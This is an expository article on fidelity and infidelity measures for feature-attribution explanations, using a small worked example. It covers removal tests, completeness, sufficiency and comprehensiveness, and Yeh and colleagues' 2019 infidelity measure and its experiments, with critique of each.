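# Fidelity and infidelity as measures of feature-attribution explanations, and the screening of unimportant features

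## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A feature-attribution explanation gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and people usually draw the scores as a coloured heat-map over the picture. For a text classifier, the parts are words, and for a credit model, they are entries such as income or length of credit history. Fidelity and infidelity measure whether these scores describe the model correctly.

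United States law requires a lender who refuses credit to send the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). When the decision comes from a model too complicated to read, the lender has to get those reasons from an explanation method. If the explanation is unfaithful and names the wrong factors, the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing.

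Infidelity has two meanings in this research. In the measure Yeh and colleagues published in 2019, it is the gap between the output changes an attribution predicts and the model's actual output changes. In adversarial infidelity learning, a training method from 2020, it is a second network's failure to recover the model's output from the features an explanation leaves out. Both grew out of simpler tests in which researchers remove features from an input and record how the output changes.

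### Attributions, baselines and masks

The given model is the fixed model whose outputs we want to explain. It takes an input x with features x1, x2 and so on, and outputs a single number f(x), such as the probability of the class that the model chose. A feature attribution gives each feature a score.

A feature's attribution score depends on what the input is compared with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. They represent the absence of the cause with a baseline, an input on which the output is neutral, such as an all-black picture. Other researchers use the average value of each feature or a blurred copy of the picture, or they delete words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey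 of these methods, conclude that every attribution method involves such choices and that authors should report them along with the scores.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per feature. Features with a one keep their values, and those with a zero take the baseline's value. The usual way to turn scores into a mask is to select the k features with the highest scores and mask the rest. The size of k is a convention. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words supporting each answer. It set k for each dataset to the average length of the human markings.

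### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Their worst case is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made that prediction.

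An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would bear no relation to anything the model computed.

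They conclude that measuring faithfulness should involve neither human judgement nor human-provided labels of the correct answer or the correct evidence. A person who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right for large networks, but it does not hold for models small enough to read, where anyone can check an explanation against the formula.

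Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, made a similar point with a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier recognises the car partly from the road, a correct heat-map will highlight the road, and will therefore score lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

DeYoung and colleagues measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same models and found that the method that scored higher on one often scored lower on the other. They compared attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that set how much each word contributes to a combined representation, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the given model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better with the human markings on five of the seven datasets. LIME did better on all seven when the researchers deleted the top-scoring words and recorded the fall in the model's confidence. On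 MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset where attention was the more plausible method, the average fall was 0.213 for LIME, 0.036 for attention, and 0.029 when words were deleted in random order. By this test, attention was hardly more faithful than chance on that dataset.

There is no agreed account of what a network's "reasoning process" is, so in practice researchers measure how the output responds when the input changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong somewhere, and they call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a faithful-or-unfaithful label. A fidelity score measures the degree of faithfulness from the model's behaviour, and higher is better.

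### A worked example, and two claims called fidelity

Suppose a model has three features and computes f(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x2, which does not include the third feature, x3. The output is 3 at the input x = (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0).

Setting x1 to zero removes both terms and lowers the output by 3. Setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1, and setting x3 to zero lowers it by 0. Setting all three to zero lowers the output by 3, although the individual drops add up to 4. The individual drops count the product x1·x2 twice, because setting either factor to zero removes it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who read heat-maps as explanations assume that the contributions of different parts are independent of one another, which is false even for this small model.

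Researchers use "fidelity" for two separate claims about such a model: that the selected features reproduce its output, and that the scores predict how the output changes when features change. An explanation can satisfy either without the other. The scores (3, 1, 0) predict the effect of every single removal exactly, yet keeping only the top-scoring feature, x1, gives an output of 2, while the full input gives 3. The scores (300, 100, 0) select x1 and x2, which together reproduce the output, but overstate the effect of removing either one a hundredfold.

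Fidelity also has an older use, for explanations that are themselves models, such as decision trees. In this use, it is the rate at which the simple model makes the same decisions as the original. This is close to the claim about reproducing the output, but with a whole substitute model instead of a set of features.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of scores alone does not establish what is being claimed. A reader can interpret the scores as predictions about output changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking the top few features. Someone has to choose an interpretation before the list can be tested for correctness, and different choices can lead to conflicting verdicts on the same explanation.

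### Removal tests before 2019

The simplest removal test, called occlusion, covers one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". Each feature's attribution score is the drop in output caused by removing it. In the worked example, the occlusion scores are (3, 1, 0).

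Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used removal to grade heat-maps produced by other methods. They replaced the regions of a picture with random pixel values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the output after each step. They then averaged f(x) − f(x with the top j regions removed) over j = 0, 1, …, L and over all the pictures. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the average is large. They tested 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets, replacing 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or about 16 per cent of each picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, came first on all three datasets. On one dataset, heat-maps built from plain gradients, which measure the response to tiny changes in each pixel, did worse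 than a random ranking.

Petsiuk and colleagues measured faithfulness with two curves. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, most important first, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are restored to an empty picture in the same order, so a large area is good. The choice of empty picture matters because pixels restored to a plain canvas can form a shape of their own. An oval patch, for example, may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. The researchers therefore inserted pixels into a blurred picture. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. A picture with blanked regions is also off-distribution, or unlike those the model was trained on, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned early that the output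 might fall for that reason alone.

Deleting x1, x2 and x3 in that order from the worked example gives outputs of 3, 0, 0 and 0. Starting with x2 gives 3, 2, 0 and 0, which is a worse curve. Deletion and insertion test only the ranking of the features, not the sizes of their scores, so the scores (3, 1, 0) and (300, 1, 0) get identical curves.

### Do the scores add up?

One condition on the sizes of the scores is completeness, which means they should sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Occlusion fails this condition in the worked example, since its scores sum to 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 but the output changes by 3. Two well-known methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, satisfy it. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each feature's effect over every order in which the features can switch from baseline to actual value. Integrated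 Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the worked example, both methods give (2.5, 0.5, 0) because they split the product term evenly between its factors.

More than one list of scores can be complete. The list (2, 1, 0) is also complete, and so is (0, 0, 3), which gives all the credit to the feature that the model never uses. The two methods can also disagree. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

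Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the condition from the whole input to subsets of its features. An attribution satisfies their Sensitivity-n condition if, for every subset of n features, the scores sum to the drop in the model's output when all n are removed together. Completeness is the case where n is the total number of features, and occlusion satisfies the case n = 1 by construction. The worked example is small enough to show the full test in a table.

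| Features removed | Drop in output | Sum of occlusion scores (3, 1, 0) | Sum of complete scores (2.5, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| x1 and x3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

No list of three numbers can match every row. Matching the single removals requires scores of 3, 1 and 0, but those scores don't match the row where x1 and x2 are removed together, because one number per feature can't represent interactions. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the methods they studied, including occlusion and Integrated Gradients, satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model behaves linearly.

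Since no method can be perfect, they measured how close each one comes. For each subset size, they drew 100 random subsets of an input's features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in output, then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs. Occlusion did best for very small subsets and worsened steadily as they grew. Integrated Gradients was the better choice for measuring the joint effect of many features. In the worked example, the correlation for occlusion falls from 1.00 for single features to 0.94 for pairs, while the correlation for the complete scores falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

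Correlation is a lenient standard, though. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, even though the doubled scores predict drops twice as large.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two standard measurements for selections come from DeYoung and colleagues, who built on work by Yu and colleagues. S denotes the set of selected features.

- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only S kept). Low is good.
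- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with S removed). High is good.

Both numbers are drops in output relative to the full input, so a selection that suffices perfectly has a sufficiency score of zero, which makes the name slightly awkward. When an explanation consists of scores, DeYoung and colleagues also average each measurement over several selection sizes, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent, so that the result depends less on one choice of k.

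In the worked example, selecting x1 alone gives a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 3. Selecting x2 alone gives 3 and 1, which is worse on both measures. Selecting x1 and x2 gives the ideal pair, 0 and 3. But selecting all three features also gives 0 and 3, so the two measures don't penalize a selection for including a feature that the model ignores. Selection methods therefore also need a limit on size. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) lists this limit as a separate condition, called compactness.

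### Ways for a feature to be unimportant

An unselected feature is supposed to be unimportant, and that can mean several things.

A feature may be unused, as x3 is, meaning that changing its value never changes the output on any input. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that such a feature gets a score of zero. This is about the least controversial requirement for an attribution, but checking it requires knowledge of the whole model.

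A feature may instead be redundant, with other features carrying the same information. Consider max(x1, x2) at the input (1, 1). Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Occlusion therefore gives each feature a score of zero, although together they account for the entire output. Redundancy can also be in the data. If two thermometers hang in the same room and the model uses only the first, a person could still predict the model's output from the second. Whether the second thermometer counts as important depends on whether the question is what the model uses or which features carry the information.

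Finally, a feature may have no effect on this particular input. If x1 is 0, the worked example returns 0 whatever x2 is, although x2 matters whenever x1 is 1. Researchers who explain classifiers by formal logic define this idea strictly. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and to no minimal set whose change could overturn it. At the input (0, 1, 1), x2 is irrelevant in this sense, but its Shapley value with (1, 0, 0) as the baseline is 0.5, because the average includes inputs where x1 is still 1. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) contains a small decision tree in which the irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. The paper treats this as a refutation of Shapley values. A milder reading is that the two methods concern different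 things, one this prediction alone and the other an average over altered inputs.

The test itself can also cause a zero drop on removal. At (0, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 is already 0, so "removing" it doesn't change the output, even though raising x1 to 1 would increase the output from 0 to 3.

### Why testing the selected features is not enough

If a selection passes the sufficiency test perfectly, this shows only that the output is preserved without the remaining features, which is not enough to conclude that they were rightly left out.

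The conclusion fails most plainly when features are redundant. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) searched for minimal sets of features that alone keep a model's output above a chosen threshold. In one beer review, they found three such sets with no words in common, each enough for the model to predict a positive aroma rating. An explanation that showed only one of these sets would pass the test but leave out the other two.

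The conclusion can be more badly wrong when researchers train the selector together with a predictor that receives only the selected words. Yu and colleagues describe a selector that keeps the first word of a text when the answer is negative and the last word when it is positive. The predictor can then infer the answer from the word's position, so the selection is sufficient and very compact even though the words that bear on the answer are left unselected. Yu and colleagues therefore also test the unselected words, and require the answer to be harder to predict from them than from the selected words by a fixed margin.

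Carter and colleagues also keep collecting sufficient sets until the remaining features can no longer reach the threshold. This shows that the remaining features are not sufficient by themselves, but they may still matter. In the worked example, with a threshold of 2, the procedure returns only x1 and leaves out x2, even though x2 adds 1 to the output.

The effects of features can also cancel. The model x1 + x2 − x3 outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Keeping only x1 gives 1 and removing only x1 gives 0, so selecting x1 achieves ideal sufficiency, and removing it eliminates the whole output. Yet removing only x2 would lower the output by 1, and removing only x3 would raise it by 1.

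## The infidelity measure of 2019 and the explanations that minimise it

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) kept Ancona and colleagues' comparison of predicted and actual drops in output, but replaced the correlation, which ignores the overall size of the scores, with a squared error. They change the input at random many times and average the squared difference between the drop that the attribution predicts and the actual drop. This average is the attribution's infidelity, and lower is better.

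### The definition, term by term

For an attribution φ = (φ1, φ2, …) of the output f(x), the measure is

INFD(φ) = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

- I, the perturbation, is a random list with one number per feature, to be subtracted from the input. A zero leaves a feature alone, and a number equal to the feature's distance from its baseline removes it.
- I·φ is the sum I1·φ1 + I2·φ2 + …, the drop that the attribution predicts.
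- f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that the model shows.
- E is the average over the perturbation distribution, the rule by which I is drawn.

In the worked example, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so removing x1 and x2 together gives the perturbation I = (1, 1, 0). The occlusion scores (3, 1, 0) predict a drop of 4, but the model's output drops by 3, so this perturbation contributes a squared error of 1.

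Yeh and colleagues let the user choose the perturbation distribution and suggest several. The perturbation can remove all features at once, remove a subset of them, move the input to a baseline with random noise added, or move it to a baseline drawn from several candidates. An attribution's infidelity is undefined until this distribution is chosen. Shanklin and colleagues therefore include the distribution in the definition, and also require x − I to be an input the model can accept.

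Because φ multiplies a change in the input, each score is an amount of output per unit of input. If a credit model's output rises by 2 for every thousand dollars of income, the score for income is 2, whether the applicant earns $10,000 or $100,000. Yeh and colleagues call these scores local. Multiplying a local score by the feature's distance from its baseline gives the feature's whole contribution, which they call a global score. They advise against comparing local scores with global ones. In the worked example, every feature is one unit from its baseline, so the two scores are equal.

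The unit of infidelity is the square of the output's unit. If a model's outputs and the attributions all become ten times larger, infidelity becomes a hundred times larger. Infidelities of 0.25 on one model and 16 on another therefore don't show which explanation is better. The all-zero attribution is a useful reference point. It always predicts no change, so its infidelity is the average squared drop in the output.

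### Minimising infidelity is a regression

Write Δ for the actual drop, f(x) − f(x − I). Expanding the square gives

INFD(φ) = φᵀAφ − 2bᵀφ + E[Δ²], with A = E[I Iᵀ] and b = E[I·Δ].

The matrix A holds the average product of each pair of perturbation entries, and b holds the average product of each entry with the drop. The expression is a convex quadratic in φ, and its gradient is zero where Aφ = b. If A has an inverse, the unique minimiser is φ* = A⁻¹b. This is the ordinary least squares regression of the drops on the perturbations, with no constant term.

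Yeh and colleagues also write this solution in terms of Integrated Gradients. If IG(I) is the average gradient along the line from x − I to x, completeness gives I·IG(I) = Δ, and b becomes E[I Iᵀ IG(I)]. The minimiser is then a weighted average of Integrated Gradients over many perturbations. They compare it to SmoothGrad, an earlier technique that averages an explanation over noisy copies of the input. The comparison is loose because, as they note, any other quantity that satisfies completeness could replace IG(I). The regression requires only the model's outputs.

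The matrix A has no inverse if some feature never changes. This happens with images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are black and so is the baseline, so removing those pixels changes nothing. To avoid this, Yeh and colleagues either add a small number to the diagonal of A or regress on the list of removed features instead of the pixel changes.

Several familiar explanations turn out to be minimisers for particular perturbation distributions.

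- If I is a tiny change to one randomly chosen feature, the drop is the change times the slope, so the minimiser approaches the gradient.
- If I removes one randomly chosen feature, each score has a single drop to match, and the minimiser is occlusion.
- If I always removes everything, there is only one equation to satisfy, and every attribution that obeys completeness is a minimiser.
- If I removes a random subset of s out of d features, with a weight proportional to (d − 1) / (C(d, s)·s·(d − s)), where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size, the minimiser gives the Shapley values.

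The last case needs a correction because the weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, and a probability can't be infinite. The result holds if we treat the infinite weight as a constraint that the scores must sum exactly to the drop from removing all the features. With three features, the six remaining subsets all have the same weight. In the worked example, regression on those six subsets gives (2.7, 0.7, 0.2) without the constraint and the Shapley values, (2.5, 0.5, 0), with it.

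| Perturbation distribution | Minimiser in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Tiny change to one feature | (3, 1, 0) |
| Removal of one feature | (3, 1, 0) |
| Removal of all features | any scores that sum to 3, including (0, 0, 3) |
| Shapley weights, with the sum constrained | (2.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Every subset equally likely | (2.625, 0.625, 0.125) |

The minimisers in the first three rows all have an infidelity of exactly zero under their own perturbation distributions, including (0, 0, 3), which gives all the credit to the unused feature. An infidelity of zero therefore means only that the attribution predicts how the model's output changes under the chosen perturbations.

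### Credit for an unused feature

The last row of the table has a stranger property, which Yeh and colleagues do not discuss. The short calculation below is not from their paper.

Suppose we decide whether to remove each feature by a separate fair coin toss, so that all eight subsets are equally likely. Let z1 be 1 if x1 is removed and 0 if it is kept, and define z2 and z3 likewise. The drop in output is then 3·z1 + z2 − z1·z2. The matrix A has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else, and b is (1.5, 1, 0.875). Solving Aφ = b gives φ = (2.625, 0.625, 0.125).

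| Attribution | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| (2.625, 0.625, 0.125), the minimiser | 5/64 ≈ 0.078 |
| (8/3, 2/3, 0), the best with nothing for x3 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| (2.5, 0.5, 0), the Shapley values | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| (3, 1, 0), occlusion and also the gradient | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 3), everything for x3 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 4.75 |

The attribution with the lowest infidelity gives some credit to x3, although x3 does not appear in the model. Even the attribution that gives all the credit to x3 has lower infidelity than one that is all zeros.

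The drop equals 1/4 + 2.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 − (z1 − 1/2)(z2 − 1/2). The last term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with each of the three removals, so no set of scores can capture any of it. A regression with no constant term can only approximate the constant 1/4. Every removal indicator is positive half the time, so a small positive score on each one raises the average prediction. The best approximation adds 1/8 to every score, including that of x3. The minimiser is therefore the Shapley values plus 1/8 each.

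Adding an intercept to the regression removes the effect. The coefficients become (2.5, 0.5, 0), the intercept absorbs the 1/4, and the mean squared error falls to 1/16. These coefficients equal the Shapley values because the model has only a two-way interaction, and they generally would not if the interactions involved more features. LIME fits its linear model with an intercept, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves, under assumptions about the model, that LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model never uses. In a check on wine-quality data, the coefficients of six unused features were zero apart from sampling noise.

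One reason to leave the intercept out, however, is that an intercept of 1/4 predicts a drop in the output even when nothing is removed. Another remedy is to choose perturbations that average to zero. If the changes to x3 are independent of the other changes and go up as often as down, the third entry of b and the score of x3 are both zero.

The false credit is small in this case but can be larger. One of the two new distributions that Yeh and colleagues recommend is the noisy baseline, in which x − I is the zero baseline plus independent random noise on each feature. As the noise shrinks, the minimiser in the worked example approaches (7/3, 1/3, 1/3), so in the limit the unused feature x3 gets the same score as x2. Near the baseline x1 is almost zero, so changing x2 has little effect and the local slopes are (2, 0, 0). These slopes account for only 2 of the full drop of 3, and the regression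 spreads the missing 1 evenly over the three features. An intercept would absorb the missing 1, and the scores would be (2, 0, 0). The zero for x3 is correct, but x2 also gets zero because inputs so close to the baseline hold almost no information about it.

### Max-sensitivity, and why a constant explanation minimises it

Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with a measure of how stable an explanation is. Writing Φ(y) for the explanation that a method produces at input y, they define

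max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y within distance r of x.

In the worked example, the gradient explanation at any input is (2 + x2, x1, 0). If each feature can change by at most 0.1, the first two scores can each change by at most 0.1, so the max-sensitivity is about 0.14.

Earlier proposals divided the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. In many networks the gradient jumps across a boundary, so that ratio has no upper limit. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do, and one can estimate it by sampling nearby points at random. The estimate is never too high, but it can be too low because the sample may miss the worst nearby point.

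A low max-sensitivity alone does not show that an explanation is good, since a method that returns the same list for every input, whether (0, 0, 3) or any other, has a max-sensitivity of zero. A high value is not always a fault, because a correct explanation should differ between two neighbouring inputs if the model itself responds very differently at them. Yeh and colleagues link max-sensitivity to infidelity by proving that if an explanation varies much more over a small neighbourhood than the model's output does, its infidelity must be large somewhere in that neighbourhood.

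### When smoothing improves both measures

The obvious way to lower an explanation's sensitivity is to average it over nearby inputs. The smoothed explanation at x is Φk(x) = ∫ Φ(z)·k(x, z) dz, where the kernel k sets the weight of each neighbour z. Yeh and colleagues show that this averaging can make the explanation more faithful, even though it mixes in explanations of other inputs.

The 2019 paper's appendix gives an example with two features, a and b. The function rises in a staircase pattern, so its output depends locally on only a in some strips of the plane and on only b in the neighbouring strips. The gradient is (1, 0) at (20, 11.9) and (0, 1) at (20, 12.1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18, even though the gradient at the first point implies that b is irrelevant. Averaged over a large region, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5). This average is more stable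 and better predicts the effect of changing b by more than a small amount.

Theorem 4.1 states that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at x is at most the weighted average of the original explanation's max-sensitivity over the neighbours of x. The proof relies on a kernel that depends only on the difference between x and its neighbour z, as a Gaussian does. Because the bound is an average over the neighbourhood, smoothing can still make the explanation less stable at a point where the original was unusually stable.

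Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity, and it has more conditions. It states that

INFD(Φk, x) ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) × the weighted average of INFD(Φ, z) over the neighbours z.

C1 measures how much the model's response to a perturbation varies between x and its neighbours, relative to the errors that the neighbours' explanations make about the response at x. It is small when the model responds similarly across the neighbourhood but the explanation fluctuates. C2 measures how much of those errors remains after averaging. It is at most 1, and well below 1 when some neighbours' explanations overshoot and others undershoot, so that their errors cancel.

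The bound makes sense only for C1 below 1/4, although the paper gives the condition as C1 ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71. At C1 = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2√C1 is negative, so the theorem would put a negative upper limit on a squared error. The bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood average when C2 is smaller than 1 − 2√C1. With C1 = 0.01, for example, C2 has to be below 0.8.

So smoothing helps when the explanation is noisy and the model is not. It doesn't help in the worked example, because the gradient's error is systematic. Averaging (2 + x2, x1, 0) over a symmetric neighbourhood of (1, 1, 1) returns (3, 1, 0), with the same infidelity as before. Too much smoothing can also raise infidelity. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on handwritten digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

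The 2019 paper also tests changing the model instead of the explanation. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, tends to flatten the network's response. On handwritten digits, the gradient's infidelity was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. Part of that improvement may come from the scale of the outputs, because a model whose output moves less produces smaller squared errors for any explanation, including an all-zero one.

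### The experiments on images

Yeh and colleagues tested their measures on MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), averaging over 50 images. For the main comparison, they perturbed the images by removing a random square of pixels. They argued that removing scattered single pixels destroys little information, because the surrounding pixels still show what was there. The squares were up to 10 pixels wide on MNIST, up to 15 on CIFAR-10, and 10 to 30 on ImageNet.

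The table gives infidelity, with max-sensitivity in brackets. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. It produced only noise on ImageNet, so the table has no ImageNet figure for it.

| Explanation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 (0.56) | 15.99 (1.15) | 0.25 (1.16) |
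| Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 (0.28) | 13.94 (1.15) | 0.24 (0.59) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 (0.47) | 16.03 (1.08) | 0.24 (0.93) |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.72 (0.26) | 15.90 (0.90) | 0.23 (0.48) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2.38 (0.58) | 15.99 (1.18) | 0.15 (1.09) |
| Guided Backpropagation, smoothed | 1.88 (0.29) | 13.93 (1.15) | 0.15 (0.41) |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 (0.35) | 5.78 (0.93) | – |
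| Minimiser for square removal | 0.46 (0.24) | 2.27 (0.99) | 0.04 (1.33) |

The minimiser for square removal has by far the lowest infidelity on all three datasets. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers fitted it to 20,000 random squares and then scored every method on 1,000 more squares drawn in the same way. Likewise, in a separate test on MNIST with the noisy baseline, the noisy-baseline minimiser scored 0.51 and the next best method, smoothed Integrated Gradients, scored 1.52. When Yeh and colleagues switched to the Shapley weights, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity. These results confirm that the regression works and that its solution carries over to new perturbations of the same kind, but they are not evidence that square removal is the right thing to predict.

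Comparisons between methods that were not fitted to the score are more informative. Smoothing lowered infidelity by 9 to 21 per cent on MNIST. On ImageNet it barely changed infidelity but cut sensitivity by roughly half or more. The gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet did not change, so Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset. The explanation with the lowest infidelity on ImageNet was also the least stable on that dataset.

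According to the appendix, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by whatever factor made its infidelity smallest before computing the reported numbers. This is fair to methods whose scores have no natural scale, but it gives up infidelity's advantage over correlation, because the numbers then compare only the proportions between scores. In the worked example with all subsets equally likely, the scores (300, 100, 0) have an infidelity of about 63,900 before rescaling. After rescaling, (300, 100, 0) and (3, 1, 0) both have an infidelity of 0.096, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.089.

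Rescaling also puts an upper limit on infidelity, because any explanation can be multiplied by zero to give the all-zero explanation. On CIFAR-10, three unsmoothed methods scored 15.99, 15.99 and 16.03. Such close scores may mean that all three were near the limit and predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing squares. Yeh and colleagues do not report the score of an all-zero explanation, which would settle the question.

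### The randomised network and the human test

Yeh and colleagues also ran two experiments that did not rely on the infidelity score. In one, they replaced the last layer of an ImageNet network with random numbers and compared each method's heat-maps before and after. An explanation that hardly changes when learned weights are replaced this way cannot be describing what the network learned. With signed scores, the rank correlation between the two maps was low for every method, ranging from 0.10 for the smoothed gradient to 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, with the square-removal minimiser at 0.13. With absolute values, which many people use for display, the correlation was 0.28 for the minimiser and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the others. This result favours the minimiser, but the check is only a minimum requirement, since pure noise would also pass it.

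In the other experiment, people had to work out what a model was using. The researchers made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model on pictures whose image and caption always agreed, and it came to rely on the image. For a second model, they randomised the image 60 per cent of the time, and it came to rely on the caption. Each model was right about half the time when it received only the part it did not rely on, so the researchers could be reasonably confident of the correct answer. Sixteen people then saw explanations from four methods and said which half the model had relied on.

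| Explanation | Infidelity | Accuracy of the 16 users |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Minimiser | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity agrees with human evaluation. Users were far more accurate with the explanation that minimises infidelity (0.88) than with the other three, but the design favoured it. For this test, the perturbation was defined as the removal of the left or right half of the picture. The minimiser was therefore a regression on exactly the two alternatives that users had to choose between, and the other methods had no such information. Among the other three, lower infidelity did go with higher accuracy. But each user did one task per model and method, so there were only 32 answers per method, and the three methods led to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, where guessing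 would give 16 on average. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation built around a well-chosen question can help people answer that question, but very weak evidence that infidelity ranks ordinary explanations by usefulness.

### The cost of sampling, and a deterministic alternative

With three features, one can average over all eight subsets, but for a picture one has to sample, and every sample requires another run of the model. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) measured how noisy the result is. They took a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign, computed its outputs for 640 perturbations of each picture, and repeatedly estimated infidelity from random selections of between 20 and 640 of them. The uncertainty ranges of the explanation methods overlapped heavily, so it was hard to tell the methods apart without many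 samples. The true noise is larger than the measured noise, because the bigger selections shared most of their perturbations.

Their alternative starts from the deletion test, which suits explanations that compare the input with a baseline but can give misleading results for a gradient. Suppose f(x) = 2·x1, the input is x1 = −1, and the baseline is 0. The gradient is 2, which correctly indicates that raising x1 raises the output. Replacing x1 with the baseline raises the output from −2 to 0. The deletion test counts this as an error because it assumes that removing a positively scored feature should lower the output. Iselborn and colleagues found that, for linear models, the gradient did about as well as random scores on the deletion test, even though it describes the local behaviour of these models perfectly.

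The Directed Prediction Change multiplies each step's change in output by the sign of the feature's score and the sign of the change made to the feature. A step counts as correct when the output moves in the direction the score predicts. The test runs twice, once with the most important features first and once with the least important first, and the result is a weighted area between the two curves. With 20 steps in each order, it takes 40 runs of the model and no random draws, so repeating it gives the same value.

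Iselborn and colleagues applied it to 4,744 explanation settings, most of them variants of LIME, on skin-lesion pictures and on credit records with 20 features. They used one linear model and one neural network for each dataset. On the pictures, its median running time was 577 seconds, compared with 5,714 seconds for infidelity with 640 samples. The speedup was 9.9 by the median and 8.3 by the mean.

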